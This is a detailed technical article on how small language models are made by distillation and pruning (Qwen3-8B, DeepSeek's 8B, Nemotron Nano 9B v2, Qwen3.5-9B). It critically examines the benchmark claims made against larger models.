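Distillation scored higher on every test with a tenth of the computation, but some of the gaps are smaller than they look. Each year's AIME has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and the lead of 6.8 points on AIME 2024 is about two questions. Alibaba averaged 64 attempts at each question, which removes most of the random variation in the model's answers, but the scores still depend on which 30 questions the examiners set. MATH-500 is also weak evidence, because the base version of Qwen3-8B could complete many of its problems from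 memory. The lead of 7.4 points in programming is stronger evidence.

Alibaba's Qwen team also measured the share of AIME questions that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share unchanged, at 90.0 percent for 2024 and 83.3 percent for 2025, and distillation raised it to 93.3 and 86.7 percent. The team concluded that a stronger teacher widens the range of solutions a student can find, while reinforcement learning only helps the student find the same solutions more often. That may well be true, but the conclusion is based on one more question solved on each exam.

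The GPU-hours in the table don't include training the teachers. Much of the teachers' skill came from reinforcement learning, during which the 235B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1. Distillation let Alibaba do this training once and pass the result on to six smaller models. A developer without a strong teacher wouldn't save nearly as much compute. The experiment also didn't test giving the student more of the teacher's text, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the student writing its own answers.

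The finished Qwen3-8B scored 76.0 on AIME 2024 and 62.0 on GPQA. Qwen3-32B scored 81.4 and 68.4, and the 235B model scored 85.7 and 71.1, so the 8B model came fairly close to its teachers without matching them. Alibaba's claim was about older models. In reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B beat a 32B model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, on 19 of 23 benchmarks. DeepSeek had distilled that model from its own R1. The four benchmarks Qwen3-8B lost all depend heavily on knowledge, but it trailed by more than a point on only one of them.

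Qwen3-8B needs long answers to reach these scores. It scored 76.0 on AIME 2024 with reasoning mode and 29.1 without it. Alibaba allowed up to 38,912 tokens for each AIME answer, and an answer of that length would take 34 minutes at the 19 tokens per second estimated above for a 9B model on a current iPhone.

### A replication by Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with published tools, using as its student the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not gone through Alibaba's distillation. The lab first trained it on 400,000 prompts with solutions by QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, which brought it to 60 percent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation on roughly 77,000 prompts then raised its score to 70 percent.

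The company estimated that this took 9 to 30 times fewer arithmetic operations than reaching 70 percent by off-policy training. The lower figure applies when the teacher's text already exists, and the higher one when the developer has to generate it. In GPU-hours, the lower figure would be closer to 18, because the teacher's part of the work is easy to spread over many chips.

Thinking Machines Lab extrapolated from its off-policy scores to estimate that the student would reach 70 percent at about 2 million prompts. It didn't run reinforcement learning, but used Alibaba's score of 67.6 percent and estimated that Alibaba's 17,920 GPU-hours would cost about as much as those 2 million prompts. The savings are therefore plausible and consistent with Alibaba's factor of ten, but they rest partly on estimates.

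The replication's nominal teacher was Qwen3-32B, and the company used its size to calculate the cost. But according to a side note in the post, the company actually used the finished Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better. So a raw 8B model learned from a finished 8B model and ended up 6 points below it. This is good evidence that the method is cheap, but it doesn't show a small model catching up with a larger one. The company's June 2026 update to the recipe also pairs a student and teacher of the same size, the base and finished versions of Qwen3.5-9B.

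### DeepSeek's 8B model and AIME 2024

On 29 May 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek had taken the base model Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B and trained it on reasoning text written by R1-0528, its new large model. DeepSeek wrote on the model card that this model surpassed Qwen3-8B by 10 points on AIME 2024 and matched the 235B Qwen3 model in reasoning mode. The Decoder and other outlets repeated the comparison.

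The 8B model scored 86.0 on AIME and the 235B model scored 85.7. The difference is a tenth of one question, so "matching" is a fair description of the result on this exam. But 85.7 is the same figure that Alibaba had published, which it measured with a limit of 38,912 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek allowed 64,000 tokens in its own tests. The 8B model learned to imitate text from R1-0528, which used an average of 23,000 tokens on each AIME question, so a tight limit could affect the scores.

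The two models were further apart on other tests. The web page *DeepSeek R1* lists more of DeepSeek's scores for the 8B model, and the table shows them beside Alibaba's figures for its own models and results from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek's 8B, by DeepSeek | DeepSeek's 8B, by Artificial Analysis | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.0 | 86.0 | – | 85.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.3 | 76.3 | 63.7 | 81.5 |
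| GPQA | 62.0 | 61.1 | 61.2 | 71.1 |

On the next year's AIME, DeepSeek reported that its 8B model scored 5 points below the 235B model, a gap of between one and two questions. It still beat Qwen3-32B, as *DeepSeek R1's update leads all open models* points out. But Artificial Analysis measured only 63.7 percent, nearly four questions below DeepSeek's figure and lower than the score Alibaba had reported for the original Qwen3-8B. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B*, which reproduces these results, also lists a score of 65 percent labelled only "AIME". If that is the 2024 exam, the independent score was 21 points below the one DeepSeek used for its comparison. Different limits on answer length or different prompts may explain part of the discrepancy.

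The programming scores also differ. DeepSeek reported 60.5 on LiveCodeBench, while LLMBase's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B* lists 51.3. LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time, so the two scores may come from different sets of problems.

The GPQA row is the most informative because DeepSeek and Artificial Analysis agree on it. R1-0528 scored 81.0 on GPQA, but its student scored 61.1, slightly below Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. On AIME 2024, the student came within 6 points of its teacher, which scored 91.4. The student seems to have learned the teacher's approach to competition problems much better than its knowledge of science, as one would expect if 8 billion parameters can hold only a limited number of facts. Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek's training text contained little science.

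DeepSeek's result also complicates the case for on-policy distillation. DeepSeek trained its 8B model only on the teacher's text and reported a higher AIME 2024 score than Alibaba got with both phases. But DeepSeek had a stronger teacher, and it didn't publish how many prompts it used, so we can't compare how much compute the two methods need. If DeepSeek's figures are right, though, training on long, good text from a strong teacher can improve an 8B model a lot.

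### Teachers no larger than the student

In 2026 developers increasingly distilled from teachers that were no larger than the student. One example is MiniCPM5-1B, a dense model with 1.08 billion parameters from the Chinese group OpenBMB. Its model card, which FenomAI's *MiniCPM5-1B* reproduces, describes three steps. OpenBMB first trained the model on 400 billion tokens of example answers. It then used reinforcement learning to make separate teachers for mathematics, programming, factual questions, writing and related subjects. Finally, it merged these teachers into one student by on-policy distillation, giving the student the same prompts that each teacher had been trained on.

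Developers take this detour because reinforcement learning on one subject tends to interfere with reinforcement learning on another. According to the AI infrastructure company VESSL AI, if a developer trains one model on all subjects at once, progress in one can undo progress in another. If the developer trains it on one subject after another, the model forgets the earlier ones. Averaging the weights of finished specialists is unstable. With distillation, the developer can train the specialists in parallel, and the student gets feedback on every token from the specialist in the relevant subject. Developers also use this method for large models. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialized teachers.

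OpenBMB reports that reinforcement learning and distillation together raised MiniCPM5-1B's average score on mathematics, programming and instruction following by 16 points. The share of answers that hit the token limit fell by 29 percentage points, which matters on a phone. The model card doesn't separate the effects of the two steps. OpenBMB compares the finished model only with others of about 1 billion parameters.

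In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B further on mathematics. The card of the resulting model, *Qwen3.5-9B-ERPD-003*, reports that its score rose from 72.7 to 83.8 percent on the February 2026 problems of HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. Qwen3.5-27B, three times the size, scored 84.3 percent. The teacher was a damaged copy of the 9B model, not the 27B model.

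Chen and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B write 16 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, then checked the answers against the known solutions to sort them into right and wrong. They trained a copy of the model to give every token in a right answer a probability near 1 and every token in a wrong answer a probability near 0. Nothing kept the copy close to the original, and it soon got much worse before partly recovering. They saved one version from the early collapse and another from the end. Each token's score was the logarithm of the ratio of the late version's probability to the early version's. They then trained the original model on the same answers, making high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, with a cap on each update to keep the model from drifting too far. They ran three rounds of this procedure.

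The teacher can be far worse than the student. In the same experiment with a 4B Qwen3 model, the teacher averaged 36.4 percent over five mathematics tests and the original model averaged 68.5, yet the student rose to 71.1. Chen and colleagues say they have no clear theory of when and why this works. The new information comes from checking answers, so the method is closer to reinforcement learning than to learning from a better model, and the model card describes it as a form of reinforcement learning.

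The 27B model gained from the same treatment, as the paper's own results show.

| HMMT problems | 9B before | 9B after | 27B before | 27B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 83.5 | 88.9 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| November 2025 | 84.0 | 87.3 | 89.8 | 94.1 |
| February 2026 | 72.7 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 89.2 |

The 9B model nearly caught up with the 27B model only on the 2026 problems, and only when the 27B model hadn't had the extra training. When both models had it, the gap on those problems shrank from 11.6 points to 5.4. The 2026 problems are also the fairest of the three sets, because Chen and colleagues used the February 2025 problems to choose their training settings.

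The model could write up to 192,000 tokens per answer, which would take nearly three hours at 19 tokens per second, and another language model judged whether its answers were right. The model card recommends a setting that makes answers much shorter but slightly worse. The training is also narrow. The researchers trained a separate model for programming, and its LiveCodeBench score either fell from 56.1 to 40.2 or rose to 63.7, depending on one setting.

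### Limits of distillation

Chen and colleagues offer some support for preferring reinforcement learning, at least in a modified form. Their method needs no stronger teacher, so it can improve a model that is already the best of its size, and the student sometimes outperformed its teacher. But standard reinforcement learning did poorly in their tests. It lowered the 4B Qwen3 model's score on the February 2025 HMMT problems from 56.0 to 53.2 in 50 steps. This fits Alibaba's finding that plain reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve a small model.

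A larger teacher isn't always a better one. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026) cites earlier work on image models, which found that the student's capacity limited results more than the teacher's size did. This fits Thinking Machines Lab's experience, where an 8B teacher did slightly better than a 32B one.

Ghita and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, also measured what a student loses. They cut Qwen3-32B down in steps to as little as 16 percent of its parameters, a process like the one behind Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, and trained each smaller version to sort financial headlines into 35 categories as the full model did. As the model shrank, its sorting skill declined gradually, but its scores on general-knowledge tests collapsed much earlier. Training on the teacher's reasoning and answer together recovered some of the lost general knowledge,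 while training to match the teacher's probabilities for the answer alone made the decline worse. A student can therefore perform like its teacher on the task it was trained for and be much weaker on others.

On-policy distillation may also have trouble with very long answers, which it was meant to help with. It grades each token without regard to what the token leads to later. *On Policy Distillation* (2026) describes research that found this kind of grading surprisingly brittle on long tasks. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* proposes comparing short stretches of text where the student and teacher disagree most, which makes training take 1.41 times as long. Thinking Machines Lab had tried counting later tokens towards the grade and saw no improvement, so it is unclear how serious the problem is in practice.

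Alibaba still uses reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on models that also process images, describes the same two phases of distillation for the smaller models, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles whose answers a program can check.

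## Nemotron Nano 9B v2 (2025), cut down from a larger model

The American chip maker NVIDIA made Nemotron Nano 9B v2 by pruning a trained 12B model, which means deleting layers and parts of layers, until about 9 billion parameters were left. It then trained the smaller model to imitate the original. Alibaba and DeepSeek, by contrast, distilled large models into students that already had their final size. NVIDIA released the model in August 2025, and the technical report *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes the procedure.

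### Why shrink a trained model

NVIDIA wanted the model to run on one A10G, a data-center graphics processor with about 23.7 GB of memory. The 12B model's weights alone take up 24.6 GB at 16 bits each, so they don't fit. NVIDIA set aside 5 percent of the memory for software and 1.4 GB for a component that processes images, which left 21.1 GB for the weights and a context of 128,000 tokens.

NVIDIA could have met the same target by training a 9B model from scratch, but that would have taken far more compute. It had pretrained the 12B model on 20 trillion tokens, while retraining the pruned model took about 136 billion, less than 1 percent as many. That figure excludes the trial runs NVIDIA used to decide what to cut. *Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA paper, includes trial runs in its count. It puts the total for making a 9B and a 6B model from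 the 12B model at 750 billion tokens, 480 billion of them for trials, compared with 40 trillion for training both from scratch. Some of these figures are estimates.

Pruning saves compute only if the developer wants the larger model anyway. Otherwise, the developer would have to pretrain a 12B model first, which takes more compute than pretraining a 9B one. Pruning might also produce a better model, because the student starts with weights from a stronger one, but NVIDIA's report includes no 9B model trained from scratch on the same data for comparison.

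### Mamba layers and attention layers

Because attention layers compare each new token with all earlier ones, both the KV cache and the work per token grow with the text. Nemotron Nano replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba layers. A Mamba layer keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at every token. In simplified form:

new state = a × old state + b × input

output = c × new state

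The layer computes b, c and a step size from the current token. The step size controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, so it can retain some information and drop the rest. Processing each token takes the same amount of computation and memory whether the text has 100 tokens or 100,000.

A Mamba layer has to fit all its information about the text into its state, while an attention layer can look up any earlier token. NVIDIA therefore keeps a few attention layers, spread evenly through the model. The 12B model has 62 layers: 28 Mamba layers, 28 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and 6 attention layers. The 9B model has only 4 attention layers.

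Having only four attention layers greatly reduces the memory the model needs for its cache. If those layers kept the size they had in the 12B model, each stores 2,048 numbers per token, which at 16 bits per number comes to 16 kilobytes per token for all four. A typical 8B model with 36 attention layers stores 147 kilobytes per token. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid's cache takes up about 2.1 GB and the typical model's about 18.9 GB. The hybrid's cache and its 17.8 GB of weights together just fit within NVIDIA's limit of 21.1 GB.

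NVIDIA reported that Nemotron Nano 9B v2 had up to 6 times the throughput of Qwen3-8B on an A10G GPU, with 8,000-token prompts and 16,000-token answers. But throughput here is the total tokens per second across all the answers the chip writes at once, and a smaller cache lets it write more answers at once. In one of NVIDIA's trials, the chosen 9B design wrote eight answers together at a total of 156 tokens per second, or about 20 per answer.

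A phone has one user, so most of this advantage disappears. The phone still has to read all 8.9 billion weights for each token, so its maximum speed is about the same as with any other dense 9B model. The smaller cache helps with longer texts. At 8,000 tokens it would take 0.13 GB instead of 1.2 GB, and the lower speed estimate for the iPhone 18 Pro would stay near 19 tokens per second instead of falling to 16.

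### Choosing what to remove

NVIDIA scored the parts of the model by how much they contribute, using only ordinary runs of the model and no training.

To choose which whole layers to cut, NVIDIA removed one layer at a time and measured the mean squared error between the resulting model's raw output scores and the original's. It deleted the layer whose removal changed the scores least, then measured all the remaining layers again, because a layer's importance depends on which others are still there.

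Inside a feed-forward layer, the model multiplies a token's numbers by one matrix, sets negative results to zero, squares the rest and multiplies by a second matrix. Each intermediate result is the output of one neuron. NVIDIA ran 1,024 sample texts through the model and added up each neuron's outputs. A neuron whose output is nearly always close to zero hardly affects the answer, so it can be removed, along with its row in both matrices. NVIDIA used a similar method to score embedding channels, which are the positions in the list of numbers passed from layer to layer.

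NVIDIA fixed the number of attention layers at four, as a compromise between a small cache and accuracy on long texts. It did not score the attention heads, the separate comparisons that make up an attention layer. It scored the heads of the Mamba layers, but removing them hurt accuracy, so the final model keeps them all.

NVIDIA first made versions with 52, 54 and 56 layers and retrained each on 6 billion tokens. They averaged 44.9, 47.4 and 51.5 percent on reasoning tests, so NVIDIA chose 56 layers. It then listed the ways of narrowing the 56-layer model that met the memory limit, and retrained the three largest on 19 billion tokens. Two scored about 63 percent, while the third, which had fewer Mamba heads but more neurons, scored 59.1 despite being about the same size. The table shows the version NVIDIA chose. Its layer counts by type come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* (2026), a post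 about a later model.

| | 12B original | 9B version |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba layers | 28 | 27 |
| Feed-forward layers | 28 | 25 |
| Attention layers | 6 | 4 |
| Embedding channels | 5,120 | 4,480 |
| Neurons per feed-forward layer | 20,480 | 15,680 |

Roughly 70 percent of the 3.4 billion parameters that NVIDIA removed came from the feed-forward layers, whose matrices shrank from about 5.9 billion parameters to 3.5 billion.

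### Retraining the pruned model

The 12B model, which NVIDIA had already trained to reason and chat, served as the teacher. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on existing text by minimizing the forward KL divergence. About 70 percent of the text was example answers and 30 percent was pretraining text. Models trained on this mix scored only about a point higher than those trained on mixes with 50 or 90 percent example answers.

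NVIDIA cut and retrained in stages:

1. It removed the six layers and retrained on 60 billion tokens, in pieces of 8,192 tokens.
2. It narrowed the remaining layers and retrained on 50 billion tokens in pieces of the same length, 25 billion in pieces of 49,152 and 1 billion in pieces of 262,144. The longer pieces teach the model to sustain long reasoning.
3. It trained the model to prefer successful uses of software tools over failed ones, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow instructions more precisely.
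4. It distilled from the teacher again, on 0.4 billion tokens, because the reinforcement learning had lowered the model's score on a knowledge test.
5. It used reinforcement learning once more, to make answers closer to what people prefer. This lowered other scores, so NVIDIA averaged the weights from before and after this step.

Distillation alone therefore didn't produce the finished model. The third stage was critical for tool use and instruction following, according to NVIDIA.

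### Scores before and after pruning

NVIDIA did not publish scores for the pruned model before any retraining. The earliest results come from the trial runs, which show that the model needed a lot of retraining to recover. Taghibakhshi and colleagues later tested the 12B original and the finished 9B model on the same six tests, and the table gives their scores in percent. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers per question.

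| Test | 12B original | Finished 9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 75.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.5 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| GPQA | 65.3 | 63.0 | 59.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.6 | 67.3 | 59.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 78.5 | 73.6 | 75.5 |
| Average | 77.4 | 75.6 | 72.7 |

The 9B model has a quarter fewer parameters than the larger model and scores less than 2 points lower on average. Its score fell most on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge in many subjects. On AIME, the drop was equivalent to less than one question a year. The paper gives the 9B model's average as 75.99, but the model's six scores average 75.59.

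NVIDIA also pruned the 12B base model, which had not been trained in reasoning and chat, and retrained it separately on about 480 billion tokens, with similar results. Its GSM8k score barely changed, from 91.7 to 91.4, but its MMLU score fell from 78.2 to 74.5. On a version of MMLU in eight other languages, it fell from 75.1 to 69.9, below the 72.8 of the Qwen3-8B base model. When Ghita and colleagues pruned Qwen3-32B, it also lost general knowledge before trained skill. But NVIDIA's pruned model got much worse at competition mathematics, solving 9 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 17 for the 12B base model.

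### NVIDIA's claim and the training data

On the model's release page, NVIDIA claimed "comparable or better accuracies on complex reasoning benchmarks" than Qwen3-8B, which it called the leading open model of comparable size. The claim is more modest than Microsoft's for Phi-3-mini or DeepSeek's for its 8B model, because the only larger model it involves is the 9B model's own 12B teacher. NVIDIA reports that the 9B model stays close to the teacher on most benchmarks.

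NVIDIA's model card lists eight benchmarks, and the 9B model scores higher than Qwen3-8B on all of them. It leads by 11.6 points on LiveCodeBench and 4.4 on GPQA, but by less than 3 points on AIME 2025, which is less than one question. Alibaba had reported 62.0 for Qwen3-8B on GPQA, which would cut the lead there to 2 points. The card omits MMLU-Pro, on which Qwen3-8B did better. It also omits a test of scientific programming and one of chat quality, on which even NVIDIA's 12B model had scored lower than Qwen3-8B.

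NVIDIA used other companies' models to generate much of the training data. DeepSeek's R1-0528, which was also used to train DeepSeek's 8B model, generated the answers to mathematics, science and programming questions. Qwen3-235B-A22B generated most of the conversations and examples of tool use. It was also one of the teacher models for Qwen3-8B, so the two models that NVIDIA compared had learned partly from the same source. For the pretraining text, Microsoft's Phi-4 cleaned up mathematical web pages and turned some of them into dialogues, and Qwen3-30B-A3B rephrased web text and translated questions and answers. Qwen2.5-72B wrote questions about academic papers and textbooks. NVIDIA also used several DeepSeek and Qwen models to write new science questions, starting from collections that included the training questions of GSM8k and MATH.

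One NVIDIA experiment shows how strongly such data can affect a single benchmark. NVIDIA trained an earlier 8B model on another 100 billion tokens, 5 percent of which were multiple-choice questions written by DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The resulting model scored 56.4 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 44.2 for a model trained without the questions. Its MMLU score was only slightly higher, at 73.0 compared with 72.7, and its average over commonsense tests did not improve. NVIDIA attributes the gain to the questions teaching the model to find the right answer among many wrong ones. That skill would help most on a test with ten options, such as MMLU-Pro, and is weak evidence of how much the model knows.

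The AIME 2025 scores are also in some doubt because the exam's problems may have been in the training text. The exam took place in February 2025. The model card gives September 2024 as the cutoff for pretraining data, but NVIDIA's report lists web pages from early 2025 and news up to 23 April 2025.

### The independent result and the gap to Qwen3.5-9B

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Nemotron Nano 9B v2 at 15 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Qwen3.5-9B, with the same number of parameters, scored 32, and even the 2B model in that family scored 16.

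The index result is consistent with NVIDIA's benchmark scores. LLMBase's *Nemotron Nano 9B V2 (free)* lists the individual results from Artificial Analysis, and three of the four tests that also appear on NVIDIA's model card have scores within 3 points of NVIDIA's.

| Test | NVIDIA | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 72.1 | 69.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 71.1 | 72.4 |
| GPQA | 64.0 | 57.0 |
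| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 6.5 | 4.6 |

The low index comes from other tests. The model scored 21.9 percent on Tau2, where it deals with a simulated customer and uses software tools, and 1.5 percent on Terminal-Bench Hard, where it works on a computer through typed commands. It scored 27.6 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and 21.0 on a test of reasoning over long documents. NVIDIA's card reports a lead over Qwen3-8B on RULER, another long-context test, so the hybrid design handles some long texts well despite the low score on long-document reasoning.

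The main reason for the gap is probably age. Qwen3.5-9B came out almost seven months after Nemotron Nano. Artificial Analysis compared it with an earlier Alibaba model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which scored 17. By that measure, Nemotron Nano was slightly behind models of its own generation, and Alibaba then nearly doubled its own score with a model of about the same size.

Pruning can explain only a little. On NVIDIA's tests, the 12B teacher scored less than 2 points higher on average than the 9B model, and on a test of tool use they scored 67.0 and 66.9. The training data is a more plausible explanation. Only about 3 percent of the example answers NVIDIA used to train the 12B model were about tools, while large shares covered mathematics, science and programming, where the 9B model does well.

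The length of reasoning may matter too. Qwen3.5-9B wrote unusually long answers on the index, but Artificial Analysis gave no token count for Nemotron Nano in that comparison, so it is unclear how much of Qwen's lead comes from longer answers. Even with that count, finding out would require running both models with the same token limit. Separating the effect of a model's age from that of its training data would require two models trained on the same text.

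### Later Nemotron models

Taghibakhshi and colleagues replace the separate trials with a single training run. They first rank the neurons, channels and, this time, attention heads by importance. For each batch of text, the software picks a size (6B, 9B or 12B) and trains only the most important parts up to that size. At the same time, a small extra network called the router learns how much to cut from each kind of part. All three models share one set of weights, and a user can extract the smaller ones without further training. The run used 110 billion tokens. Its 9B model averaged 75.95 on the six tests, slightly better than Nemotron Nano 9B v2, and its 6B model averaged 70.6. Training on long pieces of text helped the smallest model most, raising its AIME 2025 score from 56.9 to 68.1.

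NVIDIA used this method to cut Nemotron Nano 9B v2 down further, to Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which it released in March 2026. The smaller model has 42 layers, including as many attention layers as the 9B model. NVIDIA distilled it on 213 billion tokens, trained it on a newer set of example answers, and then used reinforcement learning on instruction following and tool use. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 GB of memory, a 4-bit version generated 18 tokens per second, up to twice as many as the 9B model.

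Dataconomy's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* lists an Artificial Analysis index score of 14.7 for the 4B model in April 2026, against 14.8 for its 9B parent, which has more than twice as many parameters. The 4B model scored 58.2 on IFBench, more than double the parent's 27.6, and 28.1 on Tau2, against 21.9. It did worse on long documents, scoring 16.7 against 21.0. Its gains on the first two tests are the best evidence that the 9B model's weak spots came more from its training than its size. The 9B model is ahead on a later version of the index with harder tests, where Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 9B V2 vs. gpt-oss-20b* gives it 7 and Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* gives the 4B model 2.

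NVIDIA trained the next Nano model from scratch. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a hybrid mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total parameters, pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. The model was more accurate than the previous generation and used less than half as many parameters per token. In *Star Elastic* (2026), Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues then used 160 billion tokens to derive versions with 23 and 12 billion total parameters from it. With several sizes in one file, they had the small version write the long reasoning and the large one write the final answer, which gave up to 16 percent higher accuracy and 1.9 times lower delay.

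The company has since pruned much larger models. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes a version of Nemotron 3 Super cut down to 75 billion total and 9 billion active parameters, partly by narrowing each expert and using fewer experts per token. According to Unsloth's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*, a similar model from October 2026 takes up 23.6 GB even at about 2 bits per weight, far too much for a phone.

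NVIDIA (2026) built its newest 4 GB model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B, by further training Google's Gemma 4 E4B instead of pruning one of its own models. On NVIDIA's selection of tests for conversational assistants, the new model scored about 40 percent higher on average than the pruned Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. On Tau2 it scored 55.1, compared with 29.2 for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and 75.1 for Qwen3.5-4B.

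## Qwen3.5-9B (March 2026) and the comparison with gpt-oss-120b

Alibaba released Qwen3.5-9B on 2 March 2026, along with three smaller models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. All four are dense models. The Qwen3.5 family started in mid-February with a mixture-of-experts model of 397 billion total parameters, and Alibaba then added several medium-sized models, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini*. The small models take images and video as well as text, and their license allows commercial use.

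VentureBeat reported the same day that the 9B model outperformed the "13.5x larger" gpt-oss-120b on important third-party benchmarks. It quoted AI educator Paul Couvert calling the 9B model as good as OpenAI's "while being 13x smaller". Qwen-Image-2512's *Qwen3.5-9B* (2026), an anonymous web guide, has "9B Model Beats 120B" in its title. The newsletter article *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* made an exception for reasoning and coding tasks.

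Other organizations wrote most of the benchmarks, but Alibaba ran its own model on them and published the results, so "third-party" is true only of the benchmarks. The text of the model card by Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the models, contains no claim about gpt-oss-120b. The headlines are based on the card's table of scores, which has gpt-oss-120b in the first column.

### The scores on the model card

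Alibaba gives scores for both models on 22 language benchmarks. The table lists them in percent, except for the translation scores, which are ratings generated by a program.

| Benchmark | Content | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions with ten options | 82.5 | 80.8 | +1.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | MMLU questions, checked for errors | 91.1 | 91.0 | +0.1 |
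| C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese | 88.2 | 76.2 | +12.0 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in 285 fields | 58.2 | 54.6 | +3.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 81.7 | 80.1 | +1.6 |
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check, such as word limits | 91.5 | 88.9 | +2.6 |
| IFBench | Newer and less familiar instructions of that kind | 64.5 | 69.0 | −4.5 |
| MultiChallenge | Conversations over several turns | 54.5 | 45.3 | +9.2 |
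| AA-LCR | Reasoning over sets of long documents | 63.0 | 50.7 | +12.3 |
| LongBench v2 | Multiple-choice questions about long texts | 55.2 | 48.2 | +7.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Student mathematics tournament | 83.2 | 90.0 | −6.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | The same tournament's autumn round | 82.9 | 90.0 | −7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Problems from programming contest sites | 65.6 | 82.7 | −17.1 |
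| OJBench | Problems from programming olympiads and university contests | 29.2 | 41.5 | −12.3 |
| MMMLU | MMLU translated into other languages | 81.2 | 78.2 | +3.0 |
| MMLU-ProX | MMLU-Pro in 29 languages | 76.3 | 74.5 | +1.8 |
| NOVA-63 | Questions from 63 fields in several languages | 55.9 | 51.1 | +4.8 |
| INCLUDE | Local exam questions from many countries | 75.6 | 74.0 | +1.6 |
| Global PIQA | Everyday physical common sense in many languages | 83.2 | 84.1 | −0.9 |
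| PolyMATH | Mathematics problems in several languages | 57.3 | 54.0 | +3.3 |
| WMT24++ | Translation, 55 languages | 72.6 | 74.4 | −1.8 |
| MAXIFE | Following instructions in many languages | 83.4 | 83.7 | −0.3 |

The 9B model leads on 14 of the 22 benchmarks. It averages 71.7 and the larger model averages 71.0, so "matches" is fair if it refers to the average on this list. Without C-Eval, the Chinese exam, the averages differ by only 0.1. The 9B model is clearly better on long documents but clearly worse on programming, so the two are not equals for someone who wants a programming assistant.

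Counting wins also gives some abilities more weight than others. Four of the 14 wins are on versions of the same exam, MMLU. The five knowledge benchmarks at the top of the table are all multiple-choice, so a model can rule out wrong options by reasoning, and none requires it to produce a fact from memory. Alibaba's separate table of image and video tests includes one that does, SimpleVQA, which consists of short factual questions about pictures. It is the only one of the 44 tests on which Qwen3.5-9B trails any of the three models Alibaba chose for comparison (GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and an older 30B Qwen model). Qwen3.5-9B scored 51.2, and the older Qwen model scored 54.3.

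In the same table, Alibaba compares its 4B model with gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open model. The 4B model also wins 14 of the 22 benchmarks, the same 14 as the 9B model. This suggests that the pattern has more to do with how each company trains its models than with their size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes text-only training data with a focus on science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, while Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on images too and advertises support for 201 languages and dialects.

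Size still matters a lot among models from the same developer. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the February announcement of the 397B model, reports scores on 25 of the language benchmarks listed on the 9B model's card, and the 397B model is ahead on all of them. It scored 70.4 on SuperGPQA to the 9B model's 58.2, and 83.6 on LiveCodeBench to the 9B model's 65.6. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 82.7 on LiveCodeBench, almost as high as the 397B model, so the 9B model was being compared with an unusually strong model in programming.

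### Where the gpt-oss scores come from

Alibaba's GPQA Diamond scores for gpt-oss match those on OpenAI's model card, 80.1 for the 120B model and 71.5 for the 20B one. OpenAI measured them at the highest of three reasoning levels. The 120B model scored 73.1 at the medium level and 67.1 at the low one. Alibaba doesn't state which level it used for the other rows, and a lower one would make gpt-oss-120b look weaker than it is.

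Alibaba reports an MMMLU score of 78.2 for the 120B model, but OpenAI reports an average of 81.3 over 14 languages. With OpenAI's figure, the 9B model would trail by 0.1 points instead of leading by 3.0, and its tally would drop to 13 of 22. The two companies may have used different prompts, or different rules for finding the answer in the model's text. The 3.1-point difference between their scores is larger than the gap between the two models in 10 of the 22 rows.
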